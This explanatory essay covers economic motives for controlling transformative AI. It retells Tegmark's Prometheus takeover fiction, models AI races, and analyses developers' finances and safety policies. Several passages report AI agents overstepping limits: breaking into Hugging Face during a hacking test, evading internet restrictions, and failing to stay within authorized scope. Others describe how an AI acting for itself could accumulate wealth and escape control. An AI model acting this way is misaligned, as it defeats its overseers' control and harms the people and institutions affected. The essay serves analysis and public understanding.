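# Economic motives for controlling transformative AI, and whether an AI could seize world markets

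## The actors, the markets and the basic terms

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that could do most of the work people are now paid to do would be very valuable to whoever controlled it, which is one reason firms and governments want such systems. A more extreme idea is that a party with a much better AI than everyone else's could take over the world's markets, by trading in them or by outselling every competitor, and use the proceeds to gain political power. In most versions of this idea, a company controls the AI. In others, a government controls it, or the AI gathers wealth for its own purposes.

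### The story in *Life 3.0*

The best-known full telling is the prelude to *Life 3.0* (2017), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. The magazine Nautilus reprinted it as *The Last Invention of Man*. The prelude is fiction, and Tegmark asks readers in a closing note whether anything remotely like it could occur.

A group of researchers inside an AI company, the Omega Team, has built a system called Prometheus and kept its progress secret. The chief executive picked the team and shares the plan. The team has made Prometheus unusually good at one task, programming AI systems, hoping that it will repeatedly redesign itself into something better. They start at nine on a Friday morning. Prometheus produces its second version by ten and its fifth by two in the afternoon, and by nightfall the team decides to use it to earn money.

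The first income comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where customers pay people small sums for small chores such as transcribing a recording or classifying an image. Prometheus can do about half of the categories acceptably. For each one, it writes a small program that does only that kind of chore. The team runs these programs on computers rented from Amazon's cloud business, under thousands of accounts in the names of invented people. Each dollar spent on rent earns more than two dollars. Customers pay after about eight hours, so the team can double its money three times a day, or grow it by about 9 percent an hour. The supply of chores then limits growth, because the team cannot take in more than about $1 million a day without drawing attention. This ceiling matters more than the growth rate, since without it $1 million would have grown past the world's annual output in about nine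 days.

In Tegmark's story, the Omegas first consider making money on the stock market but decide against it. New rules on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) have limited what traders can do. The Omegas still expect to beat other investors easily, but they expect to earn far more by selling their own products.

Computer games look better. The team estimates that $1 million of computing could yield a game that brings in $250 million in a week, or eight doublings in eight days, and that a suite of such games would soon earn $10 billion. A security specialist talks them out of it. The Omegas keep Prometheus off the internet because they do not know how its goals will change as it rewrites itself, and a game needs full access to the player's machine, which would give any hidden code a way to escape. They rule out most other software, a market of hundreds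 of billions of dollars, for the same reason.

So the team chooses films, which are purely digital and which people can watch without running unfamiliar code. A media company with no visible link to the team sells animated series at 49 cents an episode, with the first episode free, and claims to buy its material from small studios in remote places. Its revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month of launch and over $100 million a day after three months.

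The Omegas then invest the money in technology. They hire scientists and engineers at several sites and give them research reports written by Prometheus, pretending the reports come from colleagues elsewhere. Within two years these engineers are making better computer hardware than anyone has seen, which the Omegas use only to upgrade Prometheus. Front companies around the world bring other inventions to customers, including a better battery, a cheap solar panel, a cancer drug in trials, and robots that over the years replace most workers in farming, mining and manufacturing. Lawyers hide the companies' common owner behind layers of intermediaries.

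The Omegas gain political power last, and by separate means. The media company opens free news channels, deliberately runs them at a loss, wins the trust of viewers on every side, and buys out competitors who cannot match a free product. About two years after the launch, it starts to persuade them. Meanwhile, the front companies donate to local politicians and pay laid-off workers to run schools and care services. Parties whose program suits the Omegas win elections with candidates Prometheus has selected, and a charity alliance of the Omegas' companies takes over the work of governments until its budget far exceeds all of theirs combined. Coups and uprisings remove the few rulers who hold out.

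The prelude mentions trading only once more, briefly, when investment firms notice that their algorithms have stopped working and that somebody always seems to outsmart them. By then the Omegas are already rich from selling things. *Prometheus Wired*, Impett's critical essay in *New Left Review*, fairly places Tegmark in a line of physicist-popularizers from Carl Sagan to Neil deGrasse Tyson. The prelude is popular writing, with no economic model and no estimate of how likely any step is. It is useful because it spells out the steps, while shorter versions go straight from a clever machine to world domination.

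### Who holds the AI

People who fear that AI will take over the markets may have any of three parties in mind. These parties want different things and face different obstacles.

A firm uses AI for its owners. It earns by selling or trading, holds property, signs contracts, pays taxes and answers to courts and regulators. It is not always clear who the owners are. The Omegas, for example, are a faction inside a company, and they hide their work from most of it. The Mechanical Turk money appeals to them partly because it spares them awkward requests to the chief financial officer. A shareholder would have reason to object to them.

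A state uses AI for national advantage and need not make a profit. It can tax, issue currency, forbid exports and seize private property, and it may care about wealth mainly as a means to military strength or to a lead over a rival state. In Tegmark's story, the chief executive warns that powerful governments would do virtually anything to shut down the team's project or, preferably, steal its code. The distinction between firm and state is not always clear, since a government may finance, direct or take over a developer.

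An AI system acts for itself when it pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its user gave it, and gathers money as a means to that goal. It need not have feelings or consciousness to do this. Unlike firms and states, such a system has to find an account it can reach, or a company or person to hold property on its behalf. Prometheus never becomes this kind of actor. It owns nothing, and every precaution the Omegas take, including wiping the memory of its transcription program after each audio file, is meant to keep it that way. If Prometheus had escaped, the same films and patents could have earned the same money for Prometheus itself, and a law that restrains a company's directors would have been of doubtful use against it.

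### What "markets" means, and how large they are

The word "markets" can refer to three things of very different size. In financial markets, people trade claims such as shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives. Taking over these markets would mean collecting a large part of all trading profits or being able to move prices at will. In markets for goods and services, firms sell to customers, and a seller takes over by driving competitors out or buying them. The whole economy is larger still and includes everything people produce, including government services and new factories. A party that dominated it would receive most of the world's income or own most of what produces that income. The Omegas pass up financial markets at the start, take over one product market after another, and end up dominating the whole economy.

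World output, the usual measure of the whole economy, is the value of everything produced in a year minus the materials and services that producers bought from one another. The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, gives $118.2 trillion for 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026. The World Bank's figure for 2025 is $118.35 trillion, according to *Gross Domestic Product for World*, a series in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Voronoi's ranking *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) uses the IMF's October forecast for 2026, which was higher than the April one, and puts the total above $128 trillion, with $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China.

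All of these figures convert currencies at market exchange rates. A dollar buys more in poor countries than in rich ones, and the IMF's 2025 figure for the world economy is $210.3 trillion after correcting for that. The market-rate figure is the natural one to compare with a firm's dollar revenue.

No single number covers markets for goods and services, but cross-border trade in goods gives a sense of scale. World merchandise exports rose by 7.1 percent in 2025 to $26.3 trillion, according to the *Handbook of Statistics 2026* (2026) from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body. That equals 22 percent of world output but is not a share of it, because export figures include the full price of a product, parts included, each time it crosses a border, while output includes only the value that each producer adds.

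Output and exports are flows, measured per year. The values of shares and of physical capital are stocks, measured at a given moment. The estimates for both stocks below rest on rules of thumb and are good only to an order of magnitude. The shares of the world's listed companies have lately been worth somewhat more than one year of world output, or well over $100 trillion, though the total can change by a fifth within a year. Physical capital (buildings, machines, roads, power stations) is commonly worth three to four times a year's output, which at the 2025 level would be roughly $350 trillion to $475 trillion.

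Even the Omegas' early success is small compared with these sums. Their revenue of $100 million a day is $36.5 billion a year, which in the story is enough to rival the largest media groups but equals about 0.03 percent of world output in 2025.

### Terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Ordinary forecasts don't include such a change. In April, the IMF projected that world output would grow by 3.1 percent in 2026 and by the same rate in 2031. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is defined by its abilities rather than its effects. It is AI that can do essentially all the economically valuable cognitive work that people do. Either could arrive without the other. A system that did only scientific research might transform the economy without being AGI, and an AGI that was too expensive to run might change little for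 years.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model can drop out of this group without getting worse, because better ones appear. Outsiders may also misjudge where the frontier lies, since a developer can give its best model only to chosen customers, withhold it, or keep its existence secret, as the team does with Prometheus.

*Economic rent* is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use, and it usually comes from scarcity or a lack of competition. In the Mechanical Turk episode, for example, the team pays a dollar for computing and receives more than two. The surplus lasts only as long as nobody else has a Prometheus. If everyone had one, competition would push the price of the same chores down close to the cost of the computing.

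*Market power* is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level without losing most customers. A seller can earn rent without it, as the Omegas do on Mechanical Turk, where they earn a large rent while accepting whatever price customers offer, like any other worker on the site. They gain market power later, through patents on a battery or a drug that no competitor can match.

The term *decisive strategic advantage* comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses it for a lead, in technology and other means, large enough to allow its holder complete world domination. Neither the most valuable company in the world nor the country with the largest economy has such a lead. The term describes what the holder could do, whether or not the holder chooses to do it. A country or firm could gain such a lead through growth alone if it could outgrow all the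 others. The Omegas also use persuasion, elections and a few coups.

### The four claims

Without its characters, the scenario comes down to four claims:

1. Someone holds a much better AI than everyone else.
2. That AI turns into money.
3. The money turns into control.
4. Nobody stops it in time.

The claim about the lead concerns duration as much as size. An AI far ahead of its rivals for only a month may not give its owner time to build anything, and Tegmark's story has no second project close behind. The claim about money requires customers or trading partners with enough to spend, and a source of income that doesn't run out as Mechanical Turk did. The claim about control is separate because a company can make enormous profits and still obey the law, pay its taxes and lose a case in court. The Omegas gain power by spending their money on news channels, candidates and public services,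 and each of those purchases has to work. The last claim concerns the time available for competitors, regulators, governments, customers and the team's own staff to notice and respond, which in the story is several years.

The scenario requires all four claims to be true. A firm with a superb AI does not take over the markets if it cannot find enough buyers, or if it makes a fortune and then loses it to a tax or a rival. The scenario can therefore be unlikely even if each claim looks likely. Its probability is the probability of a lead, times the probability of money given the lead, times the probability of control given both, times the probability that nobody intervenes given all the rest. If each of these had a hypothetical value of 80 percent, the product would be 41 percent; at 50 percent each, it would be about 6 percent.

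The word "given" matters in that calculation because the claims affect one another. Money can buy computing power and so lengthen the lead, but it also attracts notice, which is why the Omegas limit their first business to $1 million a day. The claims must also be true of the same actor and the same kind of market. A frightening case that combines a firm's lead in AI, the sums that change hands in financial markets and the coercive powers of a state applies only if one party has all three at once.

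## What control of advanced AI is worth, and the race for it

An AI could make money for its owner by doing work that people now do for wages, by speeding up research, or by giving the owner market power.

### Where the money would come from

Wages are the largest pool of income that the owner of an advanced AI could capture. The International Labour Organization estimates that labor receives a little over half of world income, or about $60 trillion a year at the 2025 level of output. If an AI took over the work that earns a tenth of that and its owner charged employers half of what the workers had cost, the owner would take in $3 trillion a year and employers would save $3 trillion. The workers would lose $6 trillion unless they found other jobs. If a second supplier had an equally good system, the price would fall and most of the gain would go to employers and their customers.

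So far, there is little sign of such a shift. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites Dallas Federal Reserve research which found that total US employment grew by about 2.5 percent after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while employment in computer systems design and related services fell by 5 percent. Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labor and capital) by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in late 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth, or nearly 20 percent over a decade. In an economy of about $32.6 trillion, those gains would be worth roughly $0.2 trillion and $6 trillion a year, respectively. The two measures differ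 slightly, Acemoglu was writing about much weaker models, and Anthropic has an interest in the higher number.

AI that speeds up research could be worth more than the salaries of the researchers it replaces, because people can use an invention over and over. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that AI working with people could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). But inventors usually keep little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that US innovators had captured about 2 percent of it, and that competitors and customers got the rest.

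Research on AI itself may be different, since a developer can keep the results secret and use them to build its next model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's investor prospectus to mean that the core of its business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

Market power would let an owner keep more of all these gains. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a common measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of sellers' percentage shares. A single seller scores 10,000, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, roughly the score for eight or nine equal firms. Advanced packaging of AI chips scored 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced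 chips scored 10,000. On these figures, the developers' suppliers are better placed to charge high prices than the developers are.

Prices support the same conclusion. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites a Morningstar estimate that the price of AI, for the same amount of text at the same level of performance, fell by 97 percent between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. Still, the leaders earn more than their share of usage suggests. At Vercel, a platform that routes requests to many models, open-weight models handled more than half of the text in August, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers pay extra for the newest models, but the advantage doesn't last. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue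 came from models less than six months old.

### What the companies earn and spend

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Annualized revenue is the current pace of sales extended over twelve months. The figure had not changed for two months, and OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its internal plan. Anthropic reported about $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter, or roughly $68 billion a year at that pace.

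The companies that build most of the data centers spend far more. Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon planned $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, have since raised their plans.

| | Amount | Share of world output projected for 2026 | Status |
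|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, annualized revenue at end of November | about $50 billion | 0.04% | Unaudited; press report |
| Anthropic, third-quarter revenue times four | about $68 billion | 0.05% | Company figure; quarterly results are normally unaudited |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, planned capital spending in 2026 | about $725 billion | 0.57% | Company plans, as counted after first-quarter results |

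The two revenue figures aren't exactly comparable. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Revenue, like exports, also overstates a company's share of world output, because it includes what the company pays its suppliers. Even with that overstatement, the combined revenue of the two best-known AI developers equals less than 0.1 percent of world output.

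They don't yet make money from it either. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that in the third quarter OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, and Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic has also committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, or about six years of sales at the third-quarter pace. Anews gives a broader total of $895.4 billion for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year, so the company needs its next model to sell.

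Investors are paying for future profits. Anthropic went public on November 19 and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

These sums are small compared with what a company could gain in the takeover scenario. A company whose profits equaled a tenth of world output would earn about $12.6 trillion a year. At 20 times annual profit, a fairly ordinary price for a large company, it would be worth about $250 trillion. A 1 percent chance of that outcome would be worth $2.5 trillion, more than investors valued all of Anthropic at. Investors must therefore think the outcome is extremely unlikely or far off, or expect that they wouldn't be allowed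 to keep the money.

### What governments want

A government can gain from AI without controlling any of it. If its companies and citizens use AI well, its economy grows no matter who built the model. The Council on Foreign Relations essay makes this point with Microsoft's figures on the share of people who use generative AI, which rank the United Arab Emirates and Singapore near the top and the United States twenty-fourth.

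Tax revenue and exports depend more on where the developers are. When a company in one country replaces its staff with a foreign AI service, its government loses the income tax on their wages, and part of the money goes abroad to pay for the service. The developer's country gains an export, and its government can tax the profit. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) accordingly proposed that American firms sell allies the whole package of chips, models and software. The British government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) called for the country to make AI as well as buy it, and ministers said full adoption could be worth up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade.

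Governments also fear depending on a foreign supplier. China's latest five-year plan increases investment in AI-related technologies as part of a drive for self-reliance, and its leaders want higher productivity to make up for a shrinking workforce. China needs advanced chips from the American company Nvidia, which in turn relies on Chinese minerals. Akimitsu explains that a mineral may be essential to making a chip even if it is such a small part of the cost that a steep rise in its price barely changes what the chip costs. A government whose hospitals and tax offices ran on a foreign AI would also worry about being cut off, and export controls make that threat credible.

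This motive makes it hard for a government to hold its companies back. In September, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. The United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but not to slow down.

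### How much rivals spend to win

In a standard economic model of contests, usually credited to Gordon Tullock, n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each rival chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Only one rival wins, and none gets its money back.

If all rivals together spend X and one of them spends x, an extra dollar raises that rival's chance of winning by (X − x)/X². The rival keeps spending until this gain, multiplied by the value of winning, V, equals one dollar. Since the n rivals are all alike, X equals nx, so each spends V(n − 1)/n² and together they spend V(n − 1)/n.

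When more rivals compete for a prize, each spends less, but their combined spending uses up more of its value. If the prize is worth $1 trillion, two rivals spend $250 billion each, or $500 billion in total, and each gains $250 billion on average. Five rivals spend $160 billion each, or $800 billion in total. Each then has a one-in-five chance of winning and an expected gain of only $40 billion.

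The model treats all spending as lost, although a data center can earn rent for its owner whichever developer wins. The $725 billion of planned capital spending is therefore a poor guide to what anyone thinks the prize is worth. Second place earns nothing in the model, whereas several developers are selling AI systems at the same time in 2026. The model also assumes that rivals are equally skilled, can borrow without limit, and cannot respond to what others have already spent. Finally, it assumes that someone collects the prize. If haste can destroy the prize, rivals can also improve their chances of winning by accepting a greater risk that nobody collects it.

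### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that second kind of sacrifice. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

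A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team has a one-in-n chance of winning anyway, in which case it has made its own AI more dangerous for no benefit. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that number is 1 or more, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams because each is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by reducing safety. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is (n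 − 1)/n, the same as the fraction of the prize that rivals use up in the spending contest.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak, since it has little chance of winning otherwise. When every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, but it is only as safe as it can be without being overtaken. Its level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so it can be completely safe if it is far ahead but takes almost no precautions if a rival is close behind.

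The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent when there are five teams that know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. One exception to the other results is that extra teams make the race safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own strength, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

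The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure μ or e. The results depend above all on the assumption that every precaution slows development. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that developers may need some kinds of safety to make their systems work in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The model also has a single finish line, whereas real developers release many systems and can change course after a small accident, before a large one happens.

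### What the developers did in 2026

The AI market of 2026 looks most like the version of the race model in which developers know each other's capabilities. Developers publish test results, and according to TechCentral.ie, none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed on top for long. The race model predicts that developers will take few precautions when leads are small and they know each other's capabilities.

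Anthropic's change of policy in February closely fits the model, in which the leading team's safety depends on the size of its lead. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote its safety policy to drop that promise, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

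OpenAI's pauses fit less well with the idea of a race. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. These steps probably cost OpenAI money, but they came after accidents and did not stop the rest of its business. OpenAI still released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October, as PYMNTS noted.

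On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. No public accident came right before the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, and it wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

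Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, questions whether any of this shows much restraint. Only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start and can decide when it is ready. Its prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, partly to protect the model from theft, which is in the owners' interest anyway. New versions of two other models came out on November 9, ten days before the shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

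As the post says, outsiders cannot check the dates. It also says Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A delay of at least six weeks is a real sacrifice when open-weight models are about four months behind, though a small one compared with abandoning a model.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In September he had asked companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic governments and industry to manage the pace together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would admit the evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry did. The November delay goes somewhat further than that.

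People caught in the race that Armstrong and colleagues described would probably call for everyone to slow down, because each team would prefer a slower race but a team that slows down alone mostly helps its rivals. The call could also be self-serving, since a rule that binds everyone protects whoever is ahead. Either way, commercial pressure is strong enough to shape safety policy, but it did not prevent every voluntary delay.

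### Whether the market rewards safety

Amodei argues in his essay that competition can also push companies toward caution, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, he says. If so, precautions help a company hire and sell, and the model's assumption that they only hold a company back is wrong. The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own experience, and he agrees that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

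Business customers do have reasons to care about control. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts needs the agent to follow its instructions, and can switch suppliers after a bad incident. Customers care less about harm to strangers. The prospectus warned that a serious accident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported. Developers therefore have a reason to want their rivals to be careful, since they can suffer for a rival's mistake, but a careless company still bears only part of the damage it causes.

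Shareholders may press for speed, but at Anthropic their power is limited. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance their financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust generally elects a majority of the directors. These arrangements protect management from impatient investors, whether management is cautious or reckless.

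Liability law makes a developer pay for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that new rules should keep this liability in place but that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, and its shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a disaster would cost many trillions of dollars, the threat of a lawsuit is much weaker than the harm would justify, and the worst disasters may leave no courts to hear the case.

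Insurers could reward caution by charging careful developers less, but only if they can estimate the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. A company without cover bears its own losses, which gives it a reason to be careful, but no insurer inspects its safeguards or raises its premium when they are poor.

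## Selling access to an AI system or keeping it for one's own business

Most AI developers earn money by selling access to their systems. A developer with a much better AI than its rivals could instead keep it and compete with the companies that would have been its customers, as Tegmark's Omegas do. The choice matters for the takeover scenario because a developer that sells its best AI shares the benefits with its customers.

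### How the two compare

When a developer sells access to its AI system, it charges for each use. Anthropic calls this "pay-for-intelligence" and expects it to bring in the substantial majority of its revenue for the foreseeable future, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the year to September 30, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue, up from about 950 a year earlier. These customers supply the factories, licences, sales staff and their own data, and they bear the loss if a product fails.

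A developer that sells access to its AI system gets only part of what its customers gain, and those customers can leave. Meta and Microsoft have spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology but have lately been pushing their staff to use in-house tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Finding customers is also expensive. Anthropic spent 19 percent of its revenue on sales, marketing and distribution in the first half of 2026, up from 10 percent a year earlier.

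A developer that keeps its AI for internal use earns the whole profit of each business it runs, but it can run only a few. A trading firm needs capital, access to exchanges and expensive data. A drug company needs laboratories, years of trials in patients and a regulator's approval. A bank needs a charter, and an insurer needs reserves. A better AI could do much of the staff's work in all of these businesses, but it would not shorten the time patients take to respond to a drug.

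Keeping an AI for its own use is cheaper for a company that already owns businesses suited to it. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took in more than $7.8 billion over the five years to 2024, all of it from other parts of Google that used its technology, according to its British filings. Anthropic has no search engine or advertising business to improve, and it gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI tools, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

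### A worked example

Suppose a developer could use its AI to run one business that earns $10 billion a year. Capital, licences, data and staff cost $4 billion, leaving a profit of $6 billion. If the developer sells access instead, its profit is a fifth of what its customers gain.

In the first case, the AI handles customer-service calls. Ten thousand companies buy it and each saves $10 million a year. Each company saves about the same whether or not the others have the AI, so the customers gain $100 billion in total. The developer makes $20 billion.

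In the second case, the AI predicts share prices from companies' earnings reports. Ten trading firms buy it, all try to make the same trades, and prices move before most of them can profit. Their combined gain is only $1 billion, and the developer makes $200 million.

| | Customer service | Predicting share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' combined gain | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Developer's profit from selling | $20 billion | $0.2 billion |
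| Developer's profit from keeping | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Better choice | Sell | Keep |

Whether selling access earns more than keeping the AI depends on the customers' combined gain once they all have it. Selling earns more if that gain exceeds $30 billion, because a fifth of $30 billion is $6 billion. The gain is large when the AI is useful to many companies, and small when its users are competing for the same profit.

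If competition reduced the developer's share from 20 percent to 5 percent, selling the customer-service AI would bring in only $5 billion. Keeping it would not necessarily be better, because other developers would be selling equally good systems to rival call centers, and the $6 billion would shrink as well.

### Why an edge is worth less when more firms have it

*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers will increasingly keep their best models for their own use. It predicts that investors will fund developers' losses for only about one more round. Developers can't easily cut costs without falling behind, and they can't raise prices much when open-weight models catch up within 6 to 12 months. The essay therefore predicts that they will start their own companies or partner with others. Its main example is trading,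 which it says earns about $200 billion a year, although one firm could win only a limited share of that.

An edge is the return a trader expects above what the risk would normally earn. The argument depends on the essay's claim that an edge's total value is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. If one firm would earn V, then n firms earn V/n together and V/n² each. A second firm therefore reduces the first firm's income from the edge by three-quarters, and with ten firms, each earns a hundredth of what one firm would earn alone.

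In the comments, the essay's author imagines that the price of bitcoin differs by 1 percent between two exchanges. A trader who can buy and sell $100 million worth in a year makes $1 million. When a second trader competes for the same business, the gap narrows to perhaps 0.5 percent, so the two make $500,000 between them.

Inverse proportionality is only a rule of thumb. Two standard economic models of competition between a few equal firms give quite different answers. In Cournot's model, each firm decides how much to sell, and the market then sets the price. With a straight-line demand curve and constant costs, n firms together earn 4n/(n + 1)² of what a single firm would. In Bertrand's model, the firms undercut each other's prices, and two firms are enough to eliminate the profit.

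| Firms with the edge | Total profit under the essay's rule | Cournot | Bertrand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 89% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 56% | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 33% | 0% |

Total profit falls in all three, but the case for keeping an AI is much weaker if a second holder reduces the profit by 11 percent rather than by half.

A developer could also limit dilution by selling to a few customers instead of none. For example, it could sell its share-price predictions to a single trading firm that already has the money, data and licences, and charge it most of the profit. However, the firm would want proof that the predictions worked before paying, and could not easily check that the developer hadn't sold them to anyone else. According to the essay, such sales almost never make sense, because anyone with a real edge would do better to use it.

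### Why shopping centers rent out their shops

A reader of the essay asked why shopping center owners rent out units instead of running the shops themselves, and why airports do the same with coffee shops. The author replied that these owners specialize in property. Shops mostly have low margins or small markets, and other people can run them better, so the owner makes more by charging a high rent. The author agreed that many uses of AI may be similar and expected developers to keep their models to themselves only in a few very profitable industries. Developers might still sell their second-best models to everyone else.

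An AI developer can also choose something between selling access and keeping the system for its own business, by tying part of its fee to the customer's results, much as landlords often set part of a shop's rent as a percentage of its sales. In January 2024, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, made agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that could bring it nearly $3 billion if the research succeeds, plus royalties. The drug companies contribute what Isomorphic lacks, including experience of clinical trials. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that licensing and outcome-based pricing would let the company share in the value its customers create in fields such as drug discovery.

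The same reader asked how a developer could build a lasting business if everyone would have an equally good AI in 12 months. Developers had not gained a permanent lead even in AI, their own specialty. The author thought others would catch up in closer to six months but did not explain how a developer would overcome this.

A short lead is more useful in some businesses than in others. Trading profits arrive quickly, and a firm keeps them after its lead ends. A new drug usually takes a decade or more to reach patients, but a patent can protect it for 20 years from the date of filing. A developer that used a six-month lead to start a bank or a supermarket chain would lose that lead before it had opened many branches.

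The essay offers thin evidence that the change has begun. It mentions a rumor that SSI, the AI company founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is using its own models to trade. It also cites Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, which it says could plausibly help with drug discovery. Investors have also not forced Anthropic to look for a new business. Even before the company went public, Mowshowitz calculated that it had $131 billion on hand out of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive.

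### Selling products instead of models

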